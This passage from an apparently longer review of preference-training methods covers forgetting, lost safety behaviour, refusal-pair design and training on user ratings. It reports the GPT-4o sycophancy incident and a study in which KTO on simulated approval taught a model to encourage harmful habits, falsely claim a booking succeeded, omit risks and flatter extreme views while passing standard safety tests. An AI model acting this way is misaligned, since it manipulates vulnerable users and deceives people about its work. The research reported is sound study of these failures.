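DPO also undid much of the safety that OLMo-3-7B had learned from SFT on a stronger teacher's answers, while KTO and ORPO preserved it. The chosen answers in the DPO pairs were those same teacher answers, so contradictory data can't be the cause. Likelihood displacement could be the cause, but Karouzos and colleagues did not track the answers' probabilities. The damage is not inevitable, since Llama-3.1-8B kept its safety scores above 95% after the same DPO training.

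The order of training matters in a way that can't be explained by later training simply overwriting earlier training. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave only 35.2%, even though the model had then been trained on news more recently. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that learning the news style first gives later training a stable base, and that learning it last disrupts the model's ability to summarise.

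Damage also depends on how long DPO continues. *Antislop* (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B to avoid overused phrases. With DPO, the model deteriorated substantially once it ranked more than 40% of the pairs correctly. The paper's own method, FTPO, stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens once the chosen token leads by a set margin, and the model ranked nearly 100% of the pairs correctly with little damage. Raising DPO's β to 1 also limited the damage, but made it 15.9% less effective at suppressing the phrases.

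### On-policy data or negative examples

Reinforcement learning often seems to preserve old skills better than SFT. Unlike in SFT, the model learns from its own answers, and some of those answers serve as negative examples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which of these two differences matters.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same score on the new task, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As scores on the new task rose, benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

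The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task. To examine this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a tiny network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Here is an invented example for one such image.

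| | "4" | "8" | Any odd digit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| SFT on the label "8" | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.60 |

Both trained versions are right 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens correct answers the network already gave, while SFT pulls it towards whichever correct answer the data contain. In the real experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. For the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

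This divergence weights answers by the original model's probabilities, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF weights them by the trained model's. This matters for negative examples. In the earlier case of two equally likely answers, pushing one from 0.01 down to 0.0001 barely changed the RLHF penalty, but it raises this divergence from 1.6 to 3.9. If the same relationship holds for DPO, continuing to suppress an answer that the model used to give often could cause considerable forgetting while barely changing the usual penalty.

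Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data or because it uses negative examples. They compared four kinds of training, one for each combination of the two. One of them, 1-0 Reinforce, samples answers from the model but learns only from the correct ones. Like GRPO, which also learns from incorrect answers, it stayed close to the original model, and both preserved old skills better than the two methods that used fixed answers. This contradicts the explanation of Lai and colleagues (2025), who also found less forgetting but attributed it to negative examples.

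On-policy data are not strictly necessary either. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the digit network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. Sampling from the model seems to help because it keeps the training answers close to what the model would have written.

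These results concern skills unrelated to the new task, but on-policy training can still damage the behaviour it trains. Zhu and colleagues' model gave less varied answers when it was trained only on its own correct ones, and Razin and colleagues' models refused less often after DPO on pairs of responses that the models had generated.

### How durable KTO is

Direct evidence on how well behaviour learned through KTO lasts is hard to find. Karouzos and colleagues show that KTO's gains carry over to news about as well as DPO's, and that KTO preserved the safety behaviour OLMo had learned in SFT. Neither result shows whether behaviour learned through KTO survives further training. KTO's updates shrink once an answer is far from the reference point, which might keep the model closer to where it started and reduce forgetting. But KTO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, and Shenfeld and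 colleagues saw more forgetting under that condition.

A direct test would train three copies of one SFT model, one with KTO, one with DPO and one with more SFT, tuned to reach the same score on the desired behaviour. Researchers would then fine-tune all three on the same unrelated data and measure the behaviour at intervals. They would also need to give each model the opening of a bad answer and see how it continues, since a model that reliably refuses from the first word can still complete a bad answer once it has been started.

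## Evidence from released models and user feedback

Most of the experiments so far used models trained only for research. Technical reports on released models contain fewer controlled comparisons, but they show which methods developers were willing to rely on. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a family of small Chinese and English models from the video platform Bilibili. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Ring-Lite-Distill, a compact reasoning model from Ant Group. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the Olmo 3 preference data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reuses some of that data.

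All four developers used DPO after SFT. The table also includes GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives only an outline of the model's training.

| Model | Training after SFT | Source of the rejected answers | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index-1.9B-Chat | DPO on over 100,000 pairs | Sampled answers with low reward-model scores, the SFT model's answers to unsafe requests, and hand-built pairs | Two sources of refusals, without figures |
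| Ring-Lite-Distill | DPO on 23,000 pairs | The SFT model, by rules such as favouring long answers, plus 3,000 hand-curated pairs | Formatting errors before and after DPO |
| Olmo 3 | DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | For the 7B models, Qwen3-0.6B; in the Instruct version, also the losing answers from a pool of 23 open models | Reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it |
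| Instella-MoE | DPO | Qwen3-0.6B, through one of Olmo 3's datasets | DPO with and without load balancing |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Reinforcement learning with several reward signals, one based on users' ratings | The model's own low-scoring answers | None |

Four open models are too few to show how common DPO is or how rare KTO is. Hugging Face says some users have successfully run KTO on rejected answers alone, and it advises a cautious learning rate for doing so, but it doesn't name any released models trained this way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much data it used for GPT-4o or how it weighted the reward signals.

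### Two ways to build refusal pairs

Li and colleagues tried two sources of chosen answers for unsafe requests. The first was refusals written by people, which they paired with the SFT model's own responses as the rejected answers. The second was the SFT model itself, which they instructed to refuse through the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation.

Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones as training answers. The human-written refusals were very improbable under the SFT model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training towards its own refusals did not have these side effects. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when the training answers are close to what they would have written. However, Li and colleagues report no refusal rates for either version, and their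 benchmark of just over 300 prompts has no safety category.

The wording of the refusals may also have mattered. In the published example, a user asks how to make a computer virus. The human-written refusal is an apology and an invitation to ask something else, so it would fit any prompt, while the model's refusal mentions computer viruses. Rewarding the same apology after many different prompts could teach a model to give it after harmless ones too, regardless of how probable the apology was before training. Rewriting each human refusal to mention the specific request would distinguish the two explanations.

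A developer who copies the scheme should also check whether the SFT model already refuses some of the prompts. The pairs for those prompts would contain two refusals, and training on such pairs made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less.

On a three-point scale, DPO raised Index-1.9B's writing score from 2.469 to 2.593 and lowered its knowledge score from 2.218 to 2.123. The drop in knowledge was the second-largest change among the five categories, though Li and colleagues describe knowledge as essentially unchanged. Each category had only about 60 prompts, so either change could be partly due to chance.

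### Repairing a format and balancing experts

Ring-Lite-Distill often left out one of the markers that should enclose its reasoning. Its answers are so long that these few tokens have little influence on the DPO loss. Tang and colleagues therefore added 3,000 pairs in which the reasoning was consistent and the formatting differed. After DPO, the number of answers with formatting errors fell from 94 to 49, but Tang and colleagues don't state how many answers they checked. Their results table also leaves the DPO model's scores blank for all twelve benchmarks, so the effect of the repair on benchmark performance is unknown.

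In experiments for Olmo 3, reinforcement learning improved the reasoning model more after DPO than directly after SFT. A benchmark score taken immediately after DPO may therefore understate how much DPO contributes to the finished model.

Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. During training, load-balancing mechanisms keep it from overusing some of them. When the developers first ran DPO, the model became less accurate than the SFT version, although the same recipe had not harmed a dense model, which has no such sub-networks. They noted that the balancing mechanisms were set up for the higher learning rates of earlier stages, and switched them off. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, DPO then made answers more helpful and preserved reasoning.

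Hugging Face instead recommends adding a load-balancing loss during preference training to keep the sub-networks evenly used. The best setting may depend on the model. In a case like this, someone could easily blame rejected answers for damage that has another cause.

### What users' ratings record

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product supply binary labels at almost no cost, but it is hard to know whom these labels represent. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the April 2025 update, gives the number of people who use ChatGPT each week (500 million) but not the number who rate answers.

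When few users rate answers, small differences in who rates can distort the data. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user, and that 0.5% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied ones press a button. The developer receives 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so 60% of the ratings are negative even though 80% of the answers were satisfactory. KTO's label weights can compensate for the imbalance, but they can't correct the mismatch between the prompts for liked and disliked answers, which Jung and colleagues addressed, or supply the opinions of people who never rate. A missing rating can't serve as a label either, because the user may be content, bored or unaware of a mistake.

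OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The fault could be a false statement, an irritating tone or an unnecessary refusal. But the user might also dislike a correct answer or a justified refusal, and KTO would treat all of these cases alike.

A thumbs-up can also be misleading. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. People like answers that support their views, and they often rate an answer before its consequences appear. They can't see everything the model has done, such as a failed attempt to use a tool. Some may also deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

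### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

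In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, users' stored memories and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift by favouring agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

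Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

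OpenAI describes reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers and the reward signals score them. Nobody has rated these answers yet, so the system presumably needs a model that predicts ratings. KTO instead trains directly on answers that already have labels. The episode therefore did not test KTO, and is relevant to it only because both methods can use the same ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly been favourable, but they did not include a deployment test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Training had also used such ratings as a reward, so good trial results were poor evidence that the reward was working as intended.

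Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on users' ratings. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calls the use of thumbs-up data risky in his commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He believes this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on such ratings. But OpenAI describes ratings in its first account as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so only this particular reward signal may have been new.

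OpenAI's accounts confirm that the failure happened and state what the company blames for it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no results for versions of the update with one change removed, so its accounts can't show how much of the failure came from the ratings. Outsiders can observe a deployed model's behaviour, but they can rarely tell which part of the training caused it without the intermediate versions and the training data.

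### Training a model for simulated approval

Williams and colleagues had studied the risk in simulation some months earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on its own conversations. In each round:

1. The model talked to simulated users, whose backgrounds and opening messages Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated the answers from the user's point of view.
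3. The researchers marked the answers in the highest-rated conversations as desirable and those in the lowest-rated ones as undesirable. In most runs they selected one sixteenth of the conversations.
4. They ran KTO once through these examples, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

The simulated users rated on a ten-point scale, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. The labels therefore depended on rank, so the least pleased users in a round would supply the undesirable examples even if every user was pleased. A real thumbs-down requires a dissatisfied user.

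There were about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
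| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every simulated user in these runs could be won over by harmful answers, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave sensible ratings, but a minority, whom Claude had described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits and still gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The results held when the descriptions left out that these users were gullible.

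The way examples are selected may help explain why so few users were enough. If the desirable examples are the top sixteenth of all conversations, and every susceptible user gives a top rating, then the 2% of users who are susceptible supply 32% of those examples. The model can also use the background information to tell susceptible users from the rest and treat them differently, so it doesn't need one behavior that suits both groups.

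Williams and colleagues got similar behaviour without negative examples. In early experiments, they used only SFT on the highest-rated conversations, which made training slower and less reliable. They attribute the manipulation to the feedback and expect other training methods to produce it too.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behavior. Mixing in examples from two safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. In other runs, GPT-4o-mini checked conversations for harm before training, and the researchers either discarded the harmful ones or used them as undesirable examples in KTO. Both approaches often helped, but neither was consistently better. In the booking task, discarding harmful conversations stopped the model from falsely claiming success,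 but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the researchers consider harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy model scored about the same as the original. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the personal details that triggered the harmful answers.

The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to respond to particular kinds of manipulation. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because taking the harmful action always leads to a good experience. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to increase the harm further. The same behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small Llama model. The experiment shows that KTO can teach targeted manipulation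 if some users reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real users would.

### Tracing sycophancy to the preference data

A model can also become sycophantic without any ratings from users. Blank and colleagues could investigate this in Olmo 3 because its developers released the data and a version of the model from each training stage. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of eleven objections, such as insisting that it was wrong. The 7B Instruct model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

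About half of the DPO data followed the delta-learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone brought the rate at which Olmo gave in to 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the small model's answers were chosen, the rate dropped to 0.6%, well below its level after SFT.

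This is what the ratio formula for DPO's optimum predicts. Training amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, including traits that nobody intended to teach. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase. KTO and five other preference methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, so binary labels offered no protection. (The KTO labels came from the same pairs, and users' own ratings might contain a different bias.)

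The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% involved more than one turn. A search found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy had little effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset.

They also trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers and found that the ratio between how often the two teachers gave in explained 76% of the variation in how often the students did. However, larger models tend to give in more often, so this correlation may partly reflect differences in the teachers' general ability. Tülu 3's sycophancy also depended on the training data. Its official DPO stage, which used answers from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, while DPO on the two Qwen models'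 answers to the same prompts more than doubled it.
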